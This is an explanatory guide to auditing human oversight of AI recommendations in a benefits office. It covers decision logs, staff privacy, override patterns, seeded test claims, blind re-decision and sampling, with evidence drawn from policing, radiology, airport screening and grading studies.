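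The best-known finding is that police kept the software's score in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that officers were leaving the decision to an algorithm. Officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for its article *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, which also reported that the government had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

The figure is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the officers' judgement was poor. Suppose police assess 1,000 women and change 50 of the software's scores, keeping the other 95%. If the software was wrong in exactly those 50 cases, the officers caught every error. If it was wrong in 150 cases and the officers corrected only ten of them, they caught about 7% of the errors and changed 40 scores that were right.

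The 95% figure also doesn't show whether officers had already reached the same view on their own. Officers supply the answers the score depends on, so one who believes a woman is in danger could answer the doubtful questions in a way that raises her score, and would then appear to agree with the software. If officers can raise a score but not lower it, as Eticas' description suggests, the 95% also includes cases where they thought the score was too high.

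Figures on deaths are also hard to interpret without the underlying records. The New York Times analysed judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. Among all active cases, 83% had been classified as facing little risk. The women who were killed had therefore received higher scores more often, so the scores may carry some information, although the two figures cover different periods. The interior ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

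To judge the decisions, an auditor would need each woman's answers and score, the officer's own view, the protection the woman received and what happened to her afterwards. Police protection may prevent an attack that a high score predicted, so without a record of it the software could appear to have overestimated the danger.

The newspaper also found a case in which the score had influenced a court. In 2016 a judge refused a woman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state. Judges are allowed to consider the scores, but the tool was built to guide police protection, so a review of VioGén should also cover its use in court.

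Eticas recommended that officers add a written justification to each score. Ujué Agudo, a researcher the newspaper interviewed, suggested that people state their decision before they see the AI's output. Both practices would create evidence that the 95% figure does not provide.

### What to log

A log should let a reviewer reconstruct a decision months later without relying on anyone's memory. The benefits office's log needs at least seven fields, linked by a claim number.

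| Field | What a reviewer can test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether errors or overrides changed after an update | The claims may have changed at the same time |
| What the caseworker saw | Whether missing information or the screen layout misled them | They may not have read everything on the screen |
| Their view before the recommendation | Whether they already agreed or changed their mind | Recording it takes extra time |
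| Time spent | Whether some kinds of claim get less attention | An open file does not prove that anyone is reading it |
| Final decision | How often, and in which direction, they override the AI | Agreement can be right or wrong |
| Reason | Whether they relied on evidence in the claim | People may paste in a stock phrase |
| Later outcome | Whether the decision was right | It may arrive late, or never if the claimant does not appeal |

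Offices are most likely to leave out the field that records the caseworker's view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose a review covers 100 claims that the AI recommended refusing and the caseworker refused. If the caseworker already wanted to refuse 95 of them, the caseworker and the AI mostly agreed independently. If the caseworker wanted to refuse only 55, the recommendation may have changed the decision in the other 45, and the reviewer should read those first. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but without this field nobody would know they had happened.

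Asking caseworkers for a first view on every claim would slow the office down. The software could instead hide the recommendation on a random one in ten claims until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision and can no longer edit it. That would be about one claim a day for each caseworker. Caseworkers may read those claims more carefully, so reviewers should compare the final decisions on them with those on ordinary claims.

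The software can save the screen's data and layout so that a reviewer can see what the caseworker saw. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues suggest logs that nobody can alter, tools for replaying incidents, and a record of intermediate calculations such as wind estimates. A review of a decision team needs a record of the human's reasoning as well as the AI's steps. Doctronic, for example, has promised to log every decision point in its AI system, but that log would not show why a physician agreed with it.

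A badly designed reason field can bias decisions. If caseworkers must explain overriding a recommendation but not accepting one, accepting becomes the quicker choice on a busy day. The office should ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases, either on every claim or on a random sample of claims.

The parts of this log will probably be in different places. The developer holds the model version, the office holds the decision, and a tribunal may hold the outcome. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs and late or missing answers among the main obstacles to monitoring. Before the first review, the data analyst should pick twenty decided claims and try to reconstruct each one from the log, so that the office can fix any gaps in time. Some laws require logs, but the legal minimum may not be enough for this kind of review.

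### The cost to staff privacy

A log with these fields also records in detail how ten people spend their working day. Caseworkers may reasonably fear that a manager will use it to find out who is slow or who disagrees too often. If that happens, the log will also become less accurate. Caseworkers will close files early if their manager ranks them by speed, or leave files open during breaks if they have to show careful reading. Participants in the NIST workshops cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it for control.

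In a small office, coworkers may still recognise each other in the records after codes replace names. If a code shows no activity for the first two weeks of August, they can work out that it belongs to the person who was on holiday then. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern about people who use AI agents, whom others could identify from the times and details of their activity. Reviewers still need some individual records, because office averages would hide a caseworker who never overrides a recommendation.

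The office can limit the harm by restricting what it collects and who sees it. It doesn't need keystrokes, webcam images or recordings of the whole screen. Managers could see office-wide figures, while reviewers see coded individual records and only the internal auditor can match codes to names. The office should tell staff all this before logging starts and promise in writing not to use the log for pay or discipline. If reviewers find that one caseworker accepts everything, the auditor could speak to that person privately and arrange training. The office could delete the timing data after the next annual review but keep decisions and reasons for as long as claimants can appeal.

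The review must also protect claimants' privacy. Under Nolla's agreement, state-vetted outside auditors may receive data on individual patients only after the company has removed identifying details. The benefits office could do the same for statistics, if someone first links each claim to its outcome. But to judge whether a refusal was right, a reviewer must often read the claimant's letters, which are hard to anonymise. The independent committee could read a few complete files at the office and take away only its notes.

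## Examining how the team reaches its decisions

With a log in place, a reviewer can examine how caseworkers use the AI's recommendations. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and might settle the matter early. If caseworkers need a manager's permission to disagree with the AI, the reviewer already has a serious finding and can postpone any elaborate test of how well caseworkers spot the AI's errors.

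*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK regulator, is a useful starting list for examining the people who check an AI's output. In the benefits office, these "human reviewers" are the caseworkers. The ICO expects an organisation to choose qualified people, train them, keep their caseload manageable and make them independent enough to influence senior managers. The organisation should log every override with the reasons for it. It should also test decisions against a written plan that sets the sample size, target accuracy and tolerated errors, and be able to reopen decisions if it discovers a "rogue" reviewer.

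The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement, because nobody looks at the remaining decisions. That rule applies to the caseworkers, but an outside reviewer can still work from samples, since the reviewer's aim is to find out whether the caseworkers meet the standard.

### Authority and training

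The reviewer should read the office's rule on overrides, then test it. They can use a training account to accept one recommendation, override another and count the steps each takes. If accepting takes one click but overriding takes a form and a supervisor's approval, caseworkers have less freedom than the rule suggests. The reviewer should also follow twenty real overrides through to the letter that the claimant received, to check whether a supervisor reversed any of them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control, and recommends checking afterwards whether people could change outcomes.

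Caseworkers also need to know what they are supposed to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. One need they identified was a clear understanding of their role. A reviewer could ask each caseworker separately what they look for in a claim. If some say the arithmetic and others say the eligibility rules, perhaps nobody is checking the evidence.

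An attendance list is weak evidence that training has worked. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. A general warning may make people more alert without helping them recognise where errors are likely. The reviewer could ask caseworkers which kinds of claim the AI most often gets wrong, then compare their answers with the developer's error figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and the reviewer can check the course materials for these.

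Skills can also fade after training. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After clinics introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort may explain part of the fall. Some regulators already require regular practice. American nuclear reactor operators, for example, must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licence active. In the benefits office, staff can practise regularly on the claims where the software at first hides its recommendation. The reviewer should check that managers have not switched this feature off to save time.

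### Workload and time per claim

An average caseload can hide bad weeks. When two of the benefits office's ten caseworkers are absent, the other eight must each decide nearly 14 claims a day instead of 11. The reviewer should compare overrides and reading times in those weeks with those in normal weeks.

Tiredness within a day matters too. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that EU rules allow airport security staff to search X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Deciding claims is a different kind of task, so these figures do not set a limit for caseworkers, but the reviewer can use a similar method and compare the first three claims of the day with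 the last three.

To check the time per claim, the reviewer first works out how much time is available. Suppose that caseworkers can spend six hours a day on claims, after meetings, breaks and phone calls. Over 220 working days, that is 1,320 hours for 2,400 claims:

1,320 ÷ 2,400 = 0.55 hours, or 33 minutes per claim.

The reviewer should next calculate the median time in the log, separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals. The median is better than the average because one file left open over lunch can distort an average. Suppose the medians are 30 minutes for approvals and 8 minutes for refusals. To judge whether 8 minutes is enough, the reviewer needs to know how long the work takes. If experienced staff need 25 minutes to decide a sample of the same refusals without seeing the recommendation, most caseworkers are probably not reading the evidence properly. Some refusals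 are quick to decide, for instance when the claimant lives outside the area, so the reviewer should read the twenty fastest before drawing a conclusion.

The comparison also helps to find the cause. If caseworkers have 33 minutes on paper but use 8, the cause may be habit or a target that rewards speed. But if they can spend only four hours a day on claims, the available time falls to 22 minutes, which is less than the 25 they need, and more training would not solve that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a similar comparison for people who review the work of AI software tools, recommends moving an action out of the approval queue if a competent person cannot review it in the time allowed. A benefits office can't decide refusals without a person, so it would have to reduce the caseload.

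### Override patterns and reasons

The reviewer should next look at how often each caseworker overrides recommendations. If the average is 6%, someone who decides 600 claims in a quarter would be expected to override 36. If the office assigns claims at random, chance alone would usually produce between about 25 and 47. A caseworker with three overrides is far outside that range. But with ten caseworkers, there is a roughly 40% chance that at least one will fall outside it in any given quarter, so a slightly unusual figure justifies only reading some files.

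Patterns over time may be more informative than a single quarter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A review in the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence. The reviewer of the benefits office should plot each caseworker's overrides by month from the system's launch and mark every model update. A sudden change after an update suggests that the model caused it. A slow decline in overrides is harder to interpret, because caseworkers may have learned that the AI is reliable or may have stopped paying attention.

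For the same reason, a low override rate proves little on its own, as with the Spanish police who kept 95% of VioGén's scores. The rate is more useful if the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of claims and a caseworker overrides 2%. Even if all those overrides are correct, the caseworker has caught only a fifth of the errors. An override rate of 10% would not show that the caseworker was catching the errors, since all the overrides could be on claims that the AI got right.

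*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing it. That is fair over a long period or when errors are common. But if the AI made one error in every 1,000 claims, a caseworker who handled 600 claims a quarter would have no errors to override in more than half of quarters.

The reasons that caseworkers enter can show whether they thought about a claim. The reviewer should read a sample of these reasons alongside the claims, covering decisions to agree with the AI as well as decisions to override it. A good reason refers to something specific, such as a payslip that contradicts the stated income. The Dutch data protection authority expects people who review algorithmic decisions to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released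 whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The reviewer could therefore count how many reasons mention evidence that the AI did not have. They could also remove the claim numbers from thirty reasons and ask an experienced colleague to match them to the claims, which would be hard to do if the reasons were stock phrases.

### What happens to people who override often

Caseworkers who have the authority to override an AI may still be penalised for doing so. The ICO warned in 2019 that people must be confident this will not happen, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The penalty can be unintended. Suppose that each override takes 20 minutes longer than an acceptance, and one caseworker overrides 60 recommendations in a quarter. That adds 20 hours, enough time to decide roughly 36 other claims. If managers rank staff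 by claims closed, this caseworker will appear about 6% slower than a colleague who accepts every recommendation.

The reviewer should check whether, over the past year, the two or three people who overrode the AI most often got worse appraisals, moved to other work or left. Numbers this small cannot prove that overriding was the cause, so the reviewer also has to interview these people privately, including any who have left. Colleagues' beliefs matter too, because caseworkers who think someone lost a promotion for disagreeing with the AI may disagree with it less often, even if the story is false.

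People who often override the model may also be wrong. A caseworker might distrust every recommendation about self-employed claimants because of one bad experience. Before anyone praises or corrects the caseworker, a reviewer who does not know who made the original decisions should decide a sample of the same claims again. If the overrides turn out to be right, the caseworker has probably found a fault in the model that the developer should hear about.

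### How seeded cases work

Unlike the checks so far, seeded cases directly measure whether caseworkers notice when the AI is wrong. They are test cases with known answers and deliberately wrong recommendations, which the reviewer places in the normal workload. Gan and Gan recommend first defining the kind of error that people should detect. In the benefits office, this might be a recommendation to refuse a self-employed claimant because the AI counted business turnover as personal income. The reviewer then takes closed claims for which several experts agree on the right answer, changes the names and dates, and attaches the wrong recommendation.

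The test must also include claims with right recommendations, since a caseworker who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Gan and Gan combine the two results in an index from signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a signal from noise:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A caseworker who catches 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the right ones scores about 1.6. One who catches 79% but rejects 20% of the right ones gets the same score. The second caseworker is more willing to override but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. With 100 claims of each kind, the index has a standard error of about 0.25 at this level of performance, so the test can detect only large changes between years.

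Airports have done something similar for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. The software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. When screeners pressed a button to report a threat, they learned at once whether it was a test. If it was, they had to examine the bag again without the false image.

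Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on projected images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners found 79% of these items, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item. But screeners detected projected threats more often than real ones, so an office should not assume that a catch rate of 90% on seeded cases means that caseworkers catch 90% of the AI's natural errors.

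In the airport data, screeners needed about 100 projected images each before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them. As average scores rose towards the maximum, the number needed increased to 189. Where a score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, specialists recommend that this share be at least 80% and ideally 90%. Reaching those levels took an average of 214 and 481 images respectively.

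A benefits office could hardly spare the time to give each of ten caseworkers 100 seeded claims. At 33 minutes per claim, this would take 550 hours, more than two-fifths of one person's working year. Ten claims each would take 55 hours and still give the office 100 results. If caseworkers caught 60 of the 100 errors, the office's true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to decide whether there is a serious problem, but ten claims are too few to judge any one caseworker. The office should therefore use seeded cases to judge its working arrangements and leave the results out of individual appraisals.

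### Keeping seeded cases away from real claimants

An airport can safely test screeners by adding a false image to the scan of a passenger's bag, because the screeners can then look at the scan again without it. A caseworker who reads a wrong recommendation on a live claim cannot easily forget it, and the claimant may lose their income if the caseworker accepts it. The office should therefore test caseworkers only with closed or invented claims. Closed claims should come from another office, so that nobody recognises them.

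Crime laboratories have worked out many of the practical details of blind testing. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas creates mock evidence and mixes it with real casework. The target is 5% of each section's output in the previous year, according to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. Analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 tests they completed between 2015 and 2018. Forensic Resources' *Houston in the Blind* explains that disguising the tests was difficult. The laboratory also had to decide whether staff could search for the mock samples in shared databases, such as those for fingerprints and DNA.

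A false benefits claim could have similar side effects. It might trigger a payment or a letter, enter a fraud register, distort official statistics or become training data for the next model. The software should attach a hidden mark to each seeded claim that blocks all of these, and the reviewer should run five trial claims through the whole process before starting. Caseworkers may want to telephone the claimant or an employer, so someone has to be ready to answer. The internal auditor should keep the list of seeded claims and be able to withdraw any of them immediately. Real claimants could wait longer if caseworkers spend time on seeded claims, so the office should lower the normal caseload.

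Staff should know that the office uses seeded cases, but not which claims are seeded. The screeners in the airport study knew about the projected images. As soon as a caseworker decides a seeded claim, the software should reveal that it was a test and explain the right answer. This gives caseworkers some of the feedback they rarely get from real claims.

The ICO's toolkit includes a related option called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately provides misleading information to check that a person's involvement is meaningful. The wording is unclear, but it probably means giving the AI or the person misleading information to see whether the person disagrees with the AI, much like a seeded case. The literal wording, though, has the organisation provide the misleading information after the person has disagreed. That exercise would also be useful, because it would test whether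 caseworkers stick to a sound judgement when the system gives them a plausible reason to abandon it. The ICO lists mystery shopping among "options to consider", so an organisation can meet the ICO's expectations without it.

### Why seeded errors may be easier to spot

People may recognise a test by signs that a natural error would not have. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied this with 83 screeners and 600 airport images. About one image in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Screeners detected threats at odd angles more easily, but not those that passed through other objects. Without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have risen only slightly, from 11.7% to an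 estimated 12.8%.

Seeded claims could be unrealistic. An invented claimant might have no previous correspondence, or fill in every field without a spelling mistake. The wrong recommendation might also be too obviously wrong, whereas an AI's natural errors may be concentrated among claims that are hard for people too. The best source of seeded errors is therefore the AI's own past mistakes. Before using the seeded claims, the reviewer could mix them with ordinary ones and ask a few experienced people from another office to pick out the tests. Even good tests become less useful as staff learn to recognise them. This happened in American airport security, and the testers then had to devise harder tests, according to *Covert Testing*, an archived page of the US Transportation Security Administration.

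Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to overlook things that rarely occur, so airports use false threats partly to keep screeners alert. Seeding probably affects alertness less in a benefits office, where wrong recommendations are much more common than bombs in hand luggage.

Finally, seeded cases measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors, and together the systems found 93. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting information from a paper. People may not share this weakness, but the result is a good reason to include some claims in which the problem is a missing document.

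### When a checklist is enough and when to run an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as whether overseers know about automation bias or whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap and familiar, but an organisation could tick every item while its staff miss most of the AI's errors. Researchers can also observe people working with the system and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This produces evidence of how effective the oversight is, but it requires time and expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system.

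An experiment with teachers shows the uses and limits of the second approach. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was right and the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI, and then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

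| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed that an AI had given it. Their final marks were 22% further from the fair mark than under the "colleague" label, after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions. The unadjusted difference was about 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no clear difference, although the estimate is imprecise. Even when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark, although they had the list in front of them.

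The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the others. The differences between these groups were less certain, so a reviewer should not conclude that younger caseworkers need closer supervision. Teachers' opinions of the AI's ability seemed to explain much of the effect, but the researchers asked for these opinions only after the marking. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and that telling them AI can be wrong is not enough.

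Each teacher marked one imaginary exercise, without the time pressure, explanations or experience of the system that a caseworker would have, so the 22% figure cannot be used to predict what happens in a benefits office. However, a wrongful refusal resembles an overly harsh mark, which suggests that the reviewer should seed wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately. An overall catch rate could hide poor detection of one type.

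Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For the benefits office, the choice depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Cheapest adequate method | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Can caseworkers override without permission? | Checklist and a trial override | After a change to the software or the rules |
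| Do they have time to read the evidence? | Log and a timed sample of claims | After a change in staffing or caseload |
| Do they notice wrong refusals? | Seeded cases | Every year and after a major model update |
| Would a new screen layout help them notice more? | Experiment that assigns layouts at random | When the layout or the type of claim changes |

A reviewer can sometimes fail an arrangement using only a checklist. If caseworkers have no authority to override the AI, for example, an experiment would add nothing. Before passing an arrangement, the reviewer needs evidence of what people do. Seeded cases are a practical compromise because they test the office's own staff on its own kind of work.

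Neither approach can determine what counts as a right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, and that without concrete standards almost any oversight could pass as compliant. Before any caseworker sees the seeded claims, the benefits office should therefore decide which refusals it considers wrong or unfair and have the experts agree on the answers.

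## Measuring whether the team decides well

Seeded cases do not show how many of the year's 24,000 decisions were wrong, or whether the office would have done better with only the caseworkers or only the AI. To find out, a reviewer needs the right answers for a sample of real claims.

### The team, the AI alone and people alone

The reviewer compares the team's decisions with those the office would have made by following every AI recommendation, and with those caseworkers make when they see no recommendation. The AI is helping the caseworkers if the team does better than people alone, and the caseworkers are improving on the AI if the team does better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments showed that a team can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

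Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate the same questions in a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. A score may predict reoffending better than judges do but still not improve their decisions, for instance because they disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides help.

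For yes-or-no decisions, three rates describe how the team performs:

catch rate (c) = wrong recommendations that people override ÷ all wrong recommendations

wrongful override rate (w) = right recommendations that people override ÷ all right recommendations

team error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The first part of the last formula counts the AI's errors people let through, and the second counts the errors people add.

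Suppose the benefits office's AI is wrong on 1,200 of the 24,000 claims (5%), and caseworkers override 960 of its recommendations (4%). Suppose also that caseworkers without the AI would be wrong on 10% of claims. The team's error rate depends on how many of the 960 overrides are right.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 2,400 | 10% | – | – |
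| AI alone | 1,200 | 5% | – | – |
| Team, with 480 overrides right and 480 wrong | 1,200 | 5% | 40% | 2.1% |
| Team, with 900 overrides right and 60 wrong | 360 | 1.5% | 75% | 0.3% |

The override rate is 4% for both teams. If only 480 overrides are right, the caseworkers add as many errors as they remove, and the office would make the same number of errors by always following the AI. Its managers could still truthfully say that the AI had halved the error rate, because caseworkers alone would make twice as many errors. If 900 overrides are right, the team makes less than a third of the AI's errors.

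A team therefore beats the AI alone only if more than half of its overrides are right. This is hard to achieve when the AI is usually right. The example terms of reference for the office capped the wrongful override rate at 5%. With this AI, that would allow 1,140 wrong overrides, and the caseworkers would have to catch 95% of the AI's errors just to match the AI alone. The office should estimate how often the AI is wrong before setting the limit.

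Team error counts all mistakes equally, but the office may think some do more harm than others. Suppose it considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong approval. A team with 300 wrong refusals and 60 wrong approvals then scores 960 (300 × 3 + 60), while a team with 100 wrong refusals and 400 wrong approvals scores 700. The second team makes more mistakes but does less harm by this measure. The office should choose the weights before it sees any results.

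An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human work a good result requires, because that also depends on whether its wrong answers can be picked out for review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. The AI answered a clinical question and stated its confidence, and a rule then decided whether to accept the answer or send it to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its answers and the second 29.6%.

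Chatrath and colleagues choose the rule on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on held-back cases. A reviewer should test any threshold the same way, since one tuned to last year's claims will look better on those claims than on new ones. The method also needs an assumption about how well the human reviewers perform, and for this a benefits office should use its own measured catch rate.

### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI

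Radiology offers some of the best evidence on whether people are right to disagree with an AI, because specialists can look at the same scan again. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports on a study of 32,501 chest scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. Software from Aidoc checked the scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Over 18 months, radiologists and the AI disagreed on about 2.2% of scans. Specialists in chest imaging reviewed every disagreement and found the radiologist was right in 88.7%.

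The radiologists were right in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had flagged a clot, and in 89.8% of those where only they had found one. Of about 715 disagreements in total, the radiologists were right in roughly 634 and the AI in 81. If the hospitals had simply followed the AI, they would have made about 550 more errors. A reviewer who knew only that the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 2% of scans might have suspected them of rubber-stamping its results.

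*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) found the opposite result on the same task. It compared an AI's output with the original radiology reports for 3,316 patients. The two disagreed on 95 patients (2.9%), close to the rate at Northwell, but the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI 23. The radiologists had also reported more clots that were not there. A low rate of disagreement therefore doesn't show which side is right more often when they disagree.

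How often people are right when they disagree with an AI can also depend on their experience. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study in Singapore, found that the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants about mammograms, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. If the benefits office has both new and experienced caseworkers, the reviewer should calculate the share of correct overrides separately for each group.

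Two other studies compared AI-assisted radiologists with the AI alone. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), which covered bleeding inside the skull, the radiologists were right on 99.53% of scans and the AI services on 90.11%. Most of the difference came from false alarms, as the AI services raised 293 and the radiologists four. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), which covered broken bones, the radiologists were right in 93.4% of 1,143 cases and the AI in 94.1%. The two disagreed in 144 cases, and the counts imply that the radiologists were right in 68 of them.

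Neither of these comparisons includes radiologists working without the AI, so they cannot show whether the AI helped. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms. The AI had missed cancer in 14 of them. In such cases, radiologists without the AI had a 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) than radiologists who used it. A team can do worse than people alone on cases the AI misses, even if it does better overall.

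The fracture study also illustrates a problem with using disagreements to find errors. The AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76, which add up to the 144 disagreements, so the study recorded no case in which both were wrong. Some shared errors probably went unnoticed, because nobody had a reason to question a case on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. The less likely explanation is that the radiologists corrected every one of the AI's errors.

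The Northwell study probably has the same limitation. It reports that radiologists who had the AI's output detected 99.2% of clots. The published percentages give almost exactly this figure if the only clots counted as missed are those that the AI flagged and the radiologist rejected. A clot that both overlooked would not be counted. Automation bias mostly produces errors that the person and the AI share, so a reviewer of the benefits office also has to check claims on which the caseworker and the AI agreed.

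### Blind re-decision

To find shared errors, someone has to make a blind re-decision, which means deciding the claim again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first outcome. They should have the same documents as the original caseworker, so the office must remove any that arrived later, such as an appeal letter.

On about 2,400 claims a year, the software hides the AI's recommendation until a person has logged a provisional decision. The best claims to re-decide are among these, because once experts supply the right answers, the reviewer can compare people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same claims. The sample should also include some ordinary claims for comparison.

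The people who re-decide claims will make mistakes too. Suppose that one experienced colleague re-decides 400 claims and is wrong on 10% of them, the same rate as caseworkers working alone, while the AI is wrong on about 20. The colleague will correctly disagree with the AI on 18 claims and wrongly disagree on 38, so about two-thirds of the AI's apparent errors would be the colleague's.

The office therefore needs more accurate answers than ordinary decisions provide. Two experts could decide each claim separately, with more time than usual, and a third could settle any disagreement. If each expert is wrong on 3% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated, the final answer will be wrong on about one claim in 400. At 33 minutes per claim, the first two readings would take 440 hours, a third of the time one caseworker spends on claims in a year.

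A claim that confuses one expert will often confuse the others, so their mistakes will be related. Experts should be able to mark a claim as unclear. The reviewer can then check whether excluding the unclear claims changes the conclusion.

### How many claims to check

A random sample of 400 claims is large enough to estimate the team's overall error rate. If the experts find 20 wrong decisions, or 5%, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. The sample is much less useful for estimating the catch rate, which depends only on claims where the AI was wrong. There will be about 20 of these. If caseworkers caught eight of them, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the office could not tell whether its caseworkers catch more than half of the AI's errors.

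Seeded cases solve this problem because every wrong recommendation in the test counts towards the estimate. If caseworkers catch 80 out of 200, the estimate is again 40%, but the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%. Experts would have to re-decide about 4,000 randomly chosen claims to find 200 natural errors. An office can use seeded cases to track changes from year to year and random samples to check that the AI's natural errors are of the same kinds as the seeded ones.

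Reviewers can also learn more from the same number of re-decisions by sampling overrides more heavily than agreements. They must then reweight the results so that each sampled claim counts for the number of claims it represents. This example uses the year's claims from the office where only half the overrides are right.

| | Caseworker overrode the AI | Caseworker agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
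| Claims in the year | 960 | 23,040 |
| Claims re-decided | 200 | 200 |
| Claims that each one represents | 4.8 | 115.2 |
| Wrong decisions found | 100 | 6 |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the year | 480 | 691 |

Without reweighting, the team would seem to be wrong on 106 of 400 claims, or 26.5%. Reweighting gives an estimate of 1,171 wrong decisions out of 24,000, or 4.9%, close to the true figure of 5%. Reviewers can reweight only if they record how likely each claim was to be sampled.

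The extra overrides make it easier to tell whether the caseworkers improve on the AI, because the team's decisions differ from the AI's only on overridden claims. With 200 overrides in the sample, the share that are right is probably between 43% and 57%. A random sample of 400 claims would contain only about 16 overrides, which would widen the range to between 28% and 72%.

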